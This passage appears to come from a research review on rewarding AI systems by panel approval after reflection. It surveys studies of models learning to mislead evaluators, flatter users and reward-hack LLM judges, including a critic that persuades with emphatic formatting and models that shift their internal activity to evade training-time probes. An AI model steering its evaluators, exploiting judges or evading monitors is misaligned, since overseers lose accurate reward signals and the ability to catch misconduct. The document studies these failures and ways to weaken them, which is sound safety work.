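The comparison with hurried readers is a fair defence of using a reward model that has little information, though even a hurried reader can search the passage for a quotation. But the comparison doesn't explain why the model should have to answer questions about a story when it has been shown hardly any of it. A developer who noticed that almost nine in ten training questions were unanswerable would normally fix the data.

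People approved more wrong answers after the model's training, and the critics give no reason to doubt those measurements. They dispute how representative the training was. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people from a reward that can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but weak evidence of how often this happens when the model and its evaluators have the information they need.

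### When steering pays

The two studies together suggest a hypothesis: steering pays when being right is hard for the model to learn and hard for the evaluator to see. A little algebra makes the two conditions distinct. Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers they approve. Overall approval is

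$$ct+(1-c)f.$$

If training raises the share of correct answers, $c$, by $\Delta$, approval rises by $\Delta(t-f)$, where $t$ and $f$ are the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. If training instead makes wrong answers more convincing, so that $f$ rises by $\delta$, approval rises by $(1-c)\delta$. The reward for improving accuracy therefore disappears if the model can't learn to be right more often ($\Delta=0$) or if evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones ($t=f$).

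Suppose, using invented figures, that half the answers are correct at the start. A model that can work out the right answer learns to get 20 more in every hundred right. Evaluators who can check approve correct answers 60 points more often than wrong ones, while evaluators who can't check approve both equally often. Convincing prose raises approval of wrong answers by 20 points among evaluators who can't check and by 5 points among those who can.

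| Can the model find the right answer? | Can evaluators check it? | Gain in approval from being right | Gain from convincing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 points | 10 points |
| Yes | No | 0 points | 10 points |
| No | Yes | 0 points | 2.5 points |
| Yes | Yes | 12 points | 2.5 points |

The original reading experiment resembles the top row, and the full repair resembles the bottom one. Nobody has run the two conditions in between, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the model lacking the full story from the effect of the evaluator lacking it. Giving the full story to the model but not to the reward model would be informative, because a capable AI is in the same position when it answers a question its evaluators can't settle.

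### Choosing between an informed and an uninformed speaker

Economists have studied evaluators who know less than the people they judge. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reaches a fairly optimistic conclusion using a model that it applies to chatbots. In the model, a judge hears from two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each speaker states a number and wants to be selected, and the judge wants to select the expert.

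The judge also has her own estimate of the truth, which is off by at most a known margin. If her estimate is 0.4 and the margin is 0.5, the truth must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. A speaker who says −0.6 must be the quack. If both speakers' claims fall within the range, she can't tell them apart.

A quack is tempted to make claims near the middle, because they are more likely to fit whatever estimate the judge has. Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge can counteract this by favouring the more extreme claim when both are plausible. They look for an equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the one that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks his claims at random from the same distribution as true answers. Neither more elaborate debate nor a selection rule announced in advance would help the judge identify the expert more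 often.

Her accuracy depends on what she already knows. If her margin of error is $m \le 1$, the quack's random claim falls within her range with probability $m-m^2/3$. She is right half the time when the claim falls within her range and always right when it falls outside.

| Judge's margin of error | Quack's claim looks plausible | Judge selects the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 79% |
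| 1 | 67% | 67% |

A judge with no information of her own would be right half the time, so she may not reward an expert for speaking honestly. In extensions of the model, such as one where some truths are more common than others, the quack shifts towards moderate claims that the judge is likely to believe. Hörner and Onuchic connect this to sycophantic errors by chatbots.

Several assumptions limit how far the result applies to the panel. One is that exactly one speaker is an expert and both speakers know which one, but if nobody has settled a moral question, two models may both be guessing. The judge also compares two answers, whereas the panel approves or rejects one.

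### Eliciting what a model knows

A related problem arises when the AI knows something its evaluators don't. Researchers call it eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about matters its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem with causal influence diagrams.

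A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer states whatever the AI considers most probable. An evaluation simulator is an AI that answers with whatever its evaluator would believe. Suppose a human engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and an AI learns to predict the labels. The engineer is always right about easy programs, so an honest AI and an evaluation simulator give identical answers on them. If a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest AI reports the bug, while the simulator calls the program correct.

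Friedl and colleagues call an AI "robustly capable" if it chooses the best policy for its objective however circumstances change. They prove that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable AI becomes an evaluation simulator, because predicting the mistakes earns more reward than honesty does.

The other result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the AIs that score equally well in training, it may produce the simulator. Better feedback on the same questions can't rule this out, since both kinds of AI already get perfect scores on them.

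For example, a developer might train only on moral questions that the panel can think through properly in a week. A model could learn either to report what the panel would conclude under good conditions or to predict the panel's verdict after a week. Both approaches give the same answer to every training question, so training does not favour the first. They may give different answers to a question that would take years to think through.

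The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how likely this is. Real learning algorithms favour some equally successful solutions over others, and this bias might promote honesty or work against it. A developer could also use evidence from inside the model, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but offer no solution.

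They also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the answer to each question is the value of one of them. These assumptions fit a question about whether a program has a bug much better than one about whether an experiment on pigs is wrong. A moral question has a suitable variable only if there is a moral fact, or a definite considered judgment, for the AI to know.

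In the two formal models, the quack states only a number and the AI states only a value. Neither can add an argument that leads the evaluator to misread her own evidence. The panel's model writes four pages of argument, so it has a means of influence that these results do not cover.

### Whether philosophical questions resemble the cut-off stories

The two cases are very similar when it comes to checking conclusions. A panel can't look up whether experiments on pigs are wrong, just as the reward model couldn't look up what happened in the story. The model being scored may not be able to find out either. If the hypothesis above is right, the model would then get little reward for being correct and a lot for being convincing.

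Arguments are different because a reader can judge much of their quality from the text alone, including whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether a reply answers the objection it is meant to answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) propose training and testing AI on this kind of judgment. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the text and how successfully it attacked that target.

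One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique was that the moral assumption is in the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to. The same raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1. They did not need to settle whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions to score either critique.

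Cooper and colleagues also tested how reflection changes such ratings. Between four and six people independently rated each of 52 critiques, then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in meetings and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the critique itself, not because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the separate qualities, raters differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it.

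Much of this improvement may be possible without discussion. Cooper, who rated almost the entire dataset, rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and their distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She also had language models' ratings to compare with hers, but found them much less useful than looking again.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or critique, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling an intuition was.

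These results are encouraging for a panel that has a week to think, but they measure agreement rather than accuracy. The final average comes from the raters' own ratings after discussion, so moving closer to it could reflect a shared mistake. The raters also came from a small circle of researchers, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that others might have agreed less. Nobody had trained a model to write critiques that these raters would like.

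As with the cut-off stories, some ratings depended on information outside the text. One text argues that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it appeals to a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it harms some particular person. This reply seems strong at first because many people find such views intuitive, but it is weaker for a reader who knows the standard objections. Raters had to decide how much of that background to count, and they did not always agree.

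A selectively framed answer also exploits what evaluators cannot check, so whether a philosophical question resembles a cut-off story probably depends on where the decisive considerations are. A panel can find a fallacy by reading the answer, and with a week to work, it may find a known objection in a library. An objection that no one has published is as inaccessible to the panel as the story's missing pages.

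### Language models as judges of arguments

A panel can judge only a sample of answers, so most rewards would come from a model that imitates the panel. Cooper and colleagues tested how well 2025 language models could rank critiques of the same text in the order their main rater did. They weighted each mistake by the difference between her ratings of the two critiques. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, while random ranking scored 0.173. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that developers mostly train such reasoning on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to ranking critiques.

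Plausible but shallow critiques caused some of the worst errors. Claude Opus 4 gave the failed objection about Aunt Dahlia's belief a score of 0.9 and praised its precision, but had only repeated the objection without testing it.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, directly on the expert ratings. The researchers repeated the training on five splits of the data, each time testing the model on critiques it had not seen. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger judge. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after it, and to 0.053 with four times as much training.

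The model improved mostly at recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the original model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29 per cent of the worthless critiques written by language models and 10 per cent of the equally worthless ones written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. The original model may have mistaken fluency for quality. But the machine-written critiques were probably unusually good at fooling judges, because the dataset's creators had used other judge models to help select them.

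The trained judge kept most of its advantage when the researchers paraphrased the critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised their wording. But it could still be relying on other superficial features that survive paraphrasing. The researchers see the judge as a step towards a reward model for philosophy and similar subjects, and they expect models trained against it to find many ways to exploit its weaknesses.

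Evidence from other kinds of writing supports that expectation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained policies against the small judges. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the policies earned high marks even from the stronger judge, but by learning to exploit weaknesses that the judges shared. Their outputs also fooled a different judge used in a public benchmark.

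The reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the stronger judge to a similar degree before any policy was trained against them, but training against them produced very different policies. A developer who chooses a judge of moral arguments by how well it matches experts on a fixed set of critiques could therefore be badly wrong about how it will perform as a reward.

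## Changes to the loop that weaken the incentive

A judge that agrees closely with experts can still produce a poor reward signal, so choosing a better judge may not be enough. The developer can also change the loop. Researchers have proposed changes at each step from the answer to the reward, but they tested most of them on recommender systems, mathematics or toy environments, not on moral arguments.

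### Giving no credit for effects on reflection

The most direct change is to delete the arrow from the answer to reflection, at least when calculating the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides an AI's surroundings into ordinary parts, which the AI may use to earn reward, and "delicate" parts, which it should not use as a means to an end. A part is delicate if developers find it hard to say what they want there and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be delicate in this sense.

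Let $a$ be the AI's action, $\bar a$ a default action, $Z$ the delicate part, $\pi$ the policy the AI will follow afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ everything left to chance. Apart from a constant, the path-specific objective is

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that $Z$ would have had under the default action. The AI gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing $Z$, so it has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

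In one toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but somebody is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10 points. The path-specific calculation treats the person as still on the path whatever the agent does, so the short path appears to earn nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the agent knocks him into the river by accident, it then takes the short path, because the objective removes the incentive to move him but still lets the agent respond once he has moved.

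Farquhar and colleagues also used the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, and treated users' interests as delicate. They estimated how those interests would have developed by default in three ways: by simulating random recommendations, by assuming a simple natural trend, and by holding the interests at their starting values. All three methods slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added at most 15 per cent to training time.

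The interests still drifted, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations had some effect. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But they also mention a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting, so a recommender designed only to interest her would radicalise her as a side effect.

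A more basic problem with the panel's loop is that if the developer treats all of reflection as delicate, selective framing loses its 15-point advantage over ordinary answers, but better reasoning also loses its 5-point advantage.

A partial cut could still help. The developer might choose the panel's reading from the question alone, before the model answers, so that the answer can't influence which books members open. Suppose 9 of the 15 points from selective framing came from its effect on members' reading, but only 1 of the 5 points from better reasoning did. Approval would fall to 66 per cent for selectively framed answers and 64 per cent for better-reasoned ones, narrowing the gap from 10 points to 2. The drawbacks are that members could no longer follow up a useful reference in a good answer, and whoever compiled the reading list would gain influence over the verdict.

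Fixing the reading list changes what happens during the week, whereas most other partial cuts would require the developer to calculate what members would have thought if they had read something else. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't measure such effects when several steps are involved, though a simulation can compute them. Beliefs are also hard to observe, and deciding which parts of a person's thinking are delicate is itself an ethical choice.

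The framework also covers an earlier proposal called decoupled approval, in which the AI gets feedback on a different action from the one it took, so the action it took can't influence its own rating. This could work for a robot that might tamper with its controls, but a panel has to read whichever answer it judges, and that answer can influence the panel.

### Penalising changes of view

Instead of deleting the arrow, a developer can make the model pay for using it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a simulated recommender to maximise

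$$E\big[\,r(u_t)+\nu_1\,r(u_0)+\nu_2\,r(u^{\text{nat}}_t)\,\big],$$

where $r(u)$ is the value of the recommended items to someone with preferences $u$. The user's current preferences are $u_t$, and her initial ones are $u_0$. Her "natural" preferences, $u^{\text{nat}}_t$, are those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the recommender loses by moving her away from the preferences she started with or would have reached naturally.

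The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated sessions, with equal weight on all three terms.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalised recommender got about 30 per cent less engagement, but it chose items that users would also have valued had it never influenced them. It was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in that sum mainly shows that training worked. A more useful result for a real developer is that the method still worked without direct access to users' preferences. The penalised recommender reached 15.52 even when trained in a simulator learned from past clicks.

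The researchers simulated the users and designed the environment to reward shifting their preferences. They also warn that scoring by initial preferences alone would lead to a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static, which is partly why they included natural preferences. A path-specific objective makes the AI indifferent to changes in a person's views, whereas a penalty gives it a reason to prevent them.

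Penalising answers for how far they move members' views could do real damage in moral philosophy. Suppose a better-reasoned answer wins 65 per cent approval and moves members' views by 10 points on average, while an answer that repeats what they already think wins 63 per cent and moves them by 1 point. If the developer subtracts 0.3 for each point of movement, the better-reasoned answer scores 62 and the flattering one 62.7, so the penalty reverses their order. Measuring movement from where members would have ended up on their own would be fairer, but it would still penalise an argument that only the model had found.

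### Predicting a panel that never reads the answer

The developer can also change the model's task to predicting what a panel will conclude on its own. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a system of this type, called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions.

After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure". Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and its episode ends, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

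$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the outcome and $o$ the prediction. The scoring rule $S$, for example $-(F-o)^2$, is highest on average when the oracle states its honest expectation. Only erasures can earn reward, and in an erasure the answer has no readers to influence. The oracle therefore does best by stating $E(F\mid E)$, its expectation of the outcome if nobody reads the prediction.

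Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company due to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The oracle learned to predict the unread profits almost perfectly, and its published predictions remained wrong by design. An oracle scored on published predictions would instead do best by predicting 10.5 for this company, because

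$$0.7\times 6+0.6\times 10.5=10.5,$$

and the prediction would make itself true.

In the panel's case, the model might predict the probability that a panel will find pig experiments acceptable after studying them for a week. The developer hides one prediction in every hundred and convenes a panel on that question to score it. With fifty panel-weeks a year, the model could answer 5,000 questions but would learn from only fifty. The scored predictions don't affect anyone's reflection, so the model can't raise its reward by steering that reflection.

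*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, and presents it as a slightly different way to remove the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

The protection can fail if answers from one round influence another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the original oracle might then be predicting a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer. Panel members who have read the model's earlier predictions pose a similar problem. The developer would need people who had not been exposed to the model's views, and such people would become harder to find as more people used the model.

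The main drawback is that training limits the model to the panel's level of judgment. Suppose the model finds an unpublished objection that would cut the panel's support for pig experiments from 70 to 30 per cent. The panel will never see the objection, so the best prediction is still 70 per cent. Training rewards the model for predicting the panel's mistakes and does not reward it for explaining an argument that would correct them.

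Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the answer but makes the AI choose it from a short list. A model that can only answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" can't frame the evidence selectively. It could still sway a panel that trusted it, and Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an answer makes that answer more likely. A bare verdict also leaves out the argument, which is most of what people would want to examine from an AI that does philosophy.

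### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Even fifty panel-weeks a year would be expensive. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 slide deck by Evans, describes an aim very close to post-reflection approval: an AI that takes the action people would most approve of after, for example, five days of thought. One obstacle, according to Evans, is that predicting such judgments takes something like general human ability, because they draw on mathematics, experiments and moral deliberation. The other is that they are too expensive to collect in large numbers.

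*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a summary by Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, describes a proposed way to avoid collecting so many slow judgments. Researchers collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then train a program to predict the slow ones.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested this with about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Participants estimated the probability that a statement was true. Some statements were numerical comparisons, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were claims by politicians. Participants gave a first judgment after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it over the next few minutes. The programs predicted the final judgments, and the table gives their average squared error, where lower is better.

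| Method | Numerical comparisons | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best program, no slow judgments withheld from its training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best program, about 97% of slow judgments withheld | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Withholding nearly all the slow judgments did surprisingly little harm, but Evans and colleagues don't treat this as a success. Quick and slow judgments were more alike than the researchers had hoped, so quick ones could easily replace slow ones. The best programs also relied on judgments people had already made about the same question, so they would have been of little use on a new one.

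These programs predate modern language models, which can make far better use of a question's text, so the errors in the table are a poor guide to what is possible now. The data problem remains, because the longest judgments in this study took about eight minutes and the panel has a week. A program could learn very well how people revise a guess over eight minutes and still fail to predict how reading a book changes their minds.

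Evans and colleagues also suggest how a system might surpass the panel's own ability. A system that made thousands of human-like slow judgments per second might outperform any person while people could still follow what it was doing. Christiano's HCH reflects a similar hope and depends on the same assumption, that hard questions split into pieces that people can judge well.

### Rotating panels and shortening the horizon

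Other changes keep the loop's causal links but limit what the system can learn from them during training. Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ works in copy $(i+t) \bmod N$ at step $t$. If a learner gives up reward to improve its current copy, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit.

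In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, however, Krueger and colleagues found that swapping did not work well. Farquhar and colleagues later repeated that simulation 100 times and found that swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but eventually increased it. Their explanation is that swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommendations shift interests faster in this environment.

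A developer could rotate panels between versions of the model, so that no version benefits from leniency it has built up in a panel over months. Rotation would not prevent steering within the week, because the same panel reads an answer and votes on it.

The week itself may contain many decisions, since members can question the model before they vote. *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, offers a method for such sequences. An overseer scores each step as it happens, and the reward for that step is

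$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. Training maximises each step's reward separately and ignores what the step actually leads to. Any foresight the model learns therefore comes from the overseer's judgment.

For example, a panel member asks the model on Monday what she should read. In the ordinary loop, the model scores higher if the book it recommends leads her to approve its answer at the end of the week. With *MONA*, an overseer scores the recommendation on Monday by predicting how much it will help the member think, and the final vote does not affect that score. Planning a series of innocent-looking replies to win the vote would not raise the model's score.

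A single misleading reply can still fool the overseer. *MONA* acknowledges this and describes the method as reducing multi-step reward hacking in favour of single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address. The method is also awkward for the panel. The developer waited a week because flattery and false claims come to light with time, and an overseer who scores each reply immediately loses that advantage. If she instead spent a week on each reply, judging a conversation of ten replies would take ten weeks.

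### Better-informed evaluators

If the verdict must depend on people who have read the answer, the developer can make those people harder to mislead. Helper models could check the answer's claims, search for objections and list what it left out. The answer can still affect its own reward by influencing the people who judge it, but the system gains less from steering them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a 2026 Google DeepMind test of a critic of this kind during training. In each debate, one model proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, another attacks it, and a language model judges whether the solution is correct. Developers keep only the proposer's opening answer for later use. The critic's purpose is to make the reward more accurate.

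Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the proposer's accuracy soon peaked, then fell. Adding a critic let accuracy rise higher before levelling off. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's scores alone and training on the correct answers. If those two methods peaked at 60 and 80 per cent, debate would reach about 69 per cent.

The critic also learned to sway the judge with bold type, capitals and emphatic claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of its visible output because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. They acknowledge that the limit might also exclude some substantial criticism.

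A critic could be very useful to the panel because it would have an incentive to point out the failed experiments that a selectively framed answer leaves out. If its criticism cut approval of such answers from 75 to 63 per cent and left approval of better-reasoned answers at 65 per cent, training would start to favour better reasoning. But the critic's text would also influence the panel's reflection, and a critic rewarded for defeating answers might learn to make sound arguments look weak. In mathematics, the researchers could detect this failure by measuring accuracy against the known answers, but the developer of the panel's loop would see only a change in the approval rate.

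Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might show that the model had considered a strong objection and left it out. That would give the panel direct evidence of selective framing, which no critic can provide. The panel would still have to decide whether the omission was unfair or just good editing.

Evaluators can also judge advice better after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) trains models on feedback that people give after seeing simulated consequences. Across three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this benefited users significantly more than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. *MONA* instead asks the overseer to judge before the consequences arrive, so that the model can't learn to engineer them.

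A simulation might show the panel what a ban on pig experiments would do to a drug programme, but not whether the ban would be right. *RLHS* notes that a simple simulation may be inadequate for long, complicated chains of events. If the model under training also wrote the simulation, it could also steer the panel by choosing which consequences to show.

### Monitors during training

A developer can also try to catch steering during training and subtract reward whenever a monitor flags possible steering. In the user-feedback experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering harmful conversations out of the training data only partly worked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines when monitors succeed.

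Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained in three settings with a flawed reward. It could exploit the reward by cheating on programming tests, inventing facts in biographies, or endorsing a patient's mistaken diagnosis in a medical chat. The medical reward was 1 for agreeing with the physician's correct diagnosis and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistaken one.

Most of the analysis concerns the programming task. Some monitors were language models that read the output, and others were probes, small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal activity. Simple versions of both gave limited protection, and in most runs the model still learned to cheat by exploiting consistent weaknesses in the monitor.

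Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, because they follow no pattern. The researchers estimated that with a 90 per cent accurate simulated monitor, cheating was worth 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

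A monitor helps most when it misses different objections than the evaluators do, but a monitor of moral arguments probably won't make random mistakes. It would tend to miss obscure or unpublished objections, and the evaluators would miss many of the same ones.

Heavy penalties suppressed cheating better but more often taught the model to evade the monitor. The researchers trained one set of probes on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. These probes prevented cheating when the researchers repeated those runs, and also suppressed it in seven new runs. But in the new runs, the model's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probes' scores. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have missed this evasion. The result is a reason for caution about using interpretability both to inform evaluators and to train the model.

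The study also found that including easier problems reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. This fits the hypothesis that systems benefit from steering when learning to answer correctly is hard. Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography settings and improved on the simple monitors. Some versions brought cheating back to its level before training. Both settings had reference answers or checkable facts, so the researchers could tell that the improvement was real.

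### Putting the learned strategy into words

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in billions of numbers that nobody can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) instead left the model unchanged and improved its written instructions. A second language model read sample replies with their scores and proposed new instructions, and the procedure kept the revisions that raised the reward.

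One of their settings adapts the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true, such as that new streetlights are watching them. The reward favours agreement if the user trusts AI uncritically, and a sensible reply if the user is sceptical. The optimised instructions stated this strategy explicitly. Models trained by reinforcement learning also learned to treat the two groups differently, but their written reasoning rarely gave the reason.

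Because the strategy was in plain language, the researchers were able to have another model delete the offending instructions and keep the rest. Cheating fell, and replies improved by the standard the researchers cared about, although the replies scored lower under the flawed reward. However, the deleting model had been told which form of cheating to look for. The comparison also favours written instructions somewhat, because Biddulph and Carroll chose cheats simple enough for a model to carry out without any written reasoning.

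The method might also suit a panel because it needs fewer replies from the model. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many before it stopped improving, and the panel takes a week to judge each one. But the method gives up some performance where training the model itself works better.

By reading the optimised instructions, the developer could see which habits had won the panel's approval, but would still have to decide which of them steered the panel. If the developer found an instruction to open with patients whom a treatment had saved and avoid mentioning failed trials, they would know what to delete. An instruction to open with the most vivid example would be harder to assess, because good teachers do that too.

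### Scoring outcomes instead of approval

The most radical change is to stop rewarding approval altogether. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score a business plan by whether it produces a business, and medical advice by whether it produces health. The reward then depends on what happens in the world, not on a reader's opinion of the answer, so flattering a rater doesn't raise the score.

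Parts of the question about pig experiments have outcomes of this kind. The model might forecast whether a research programme will lead to an approved treatment within ten years, and software could check the model's figures against published trials. Scoring those parts separately would give the panel less to judge and the model fewer chances to mislead it.

Scoring an AI system on outcomes also gives it a reason to mislead people. A patient who is overconfident in a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, so a system scored on health could learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits. Kazeev and Phan therefore conclude that honesty must be a fixed limit on the AI's behaviour, not something it can trade against results. They would test for honesty by checking whether the confidence a model expresses matches the probabilities it computes internally.

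Someone also has to choose which outcome to use for scoring. Kazeev and Phan observe that one could score educational advice by a student's later earnings, her autonomy or the cohesion of her society, and they choose between these measures based on the user's goal. This is reasonable for a student who knows what she wants. But a person who asks whether experiments on pigs are wrong is asking which goals should count, so her goal can't be the basis for scoring the answer.

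When no outcome can be observed, Kazeev and Phan recommend using proxies that correlate with one. For slow outcomes, such as health in twenty years, a developer can establish the correlation by waiting for some of them to occur. But for a moral question, waiting would never show whether the proxy was any good.

They treat many disagreements about values as legitimate, and want an AI to present the range of reasonable views instead of a single answer. For pig experiments, that would make any one conclusion matter less. But the model could present one view through its best defender and another through its worst, and training it not to would require someone to read its summary of the views and judge whether it was fair.
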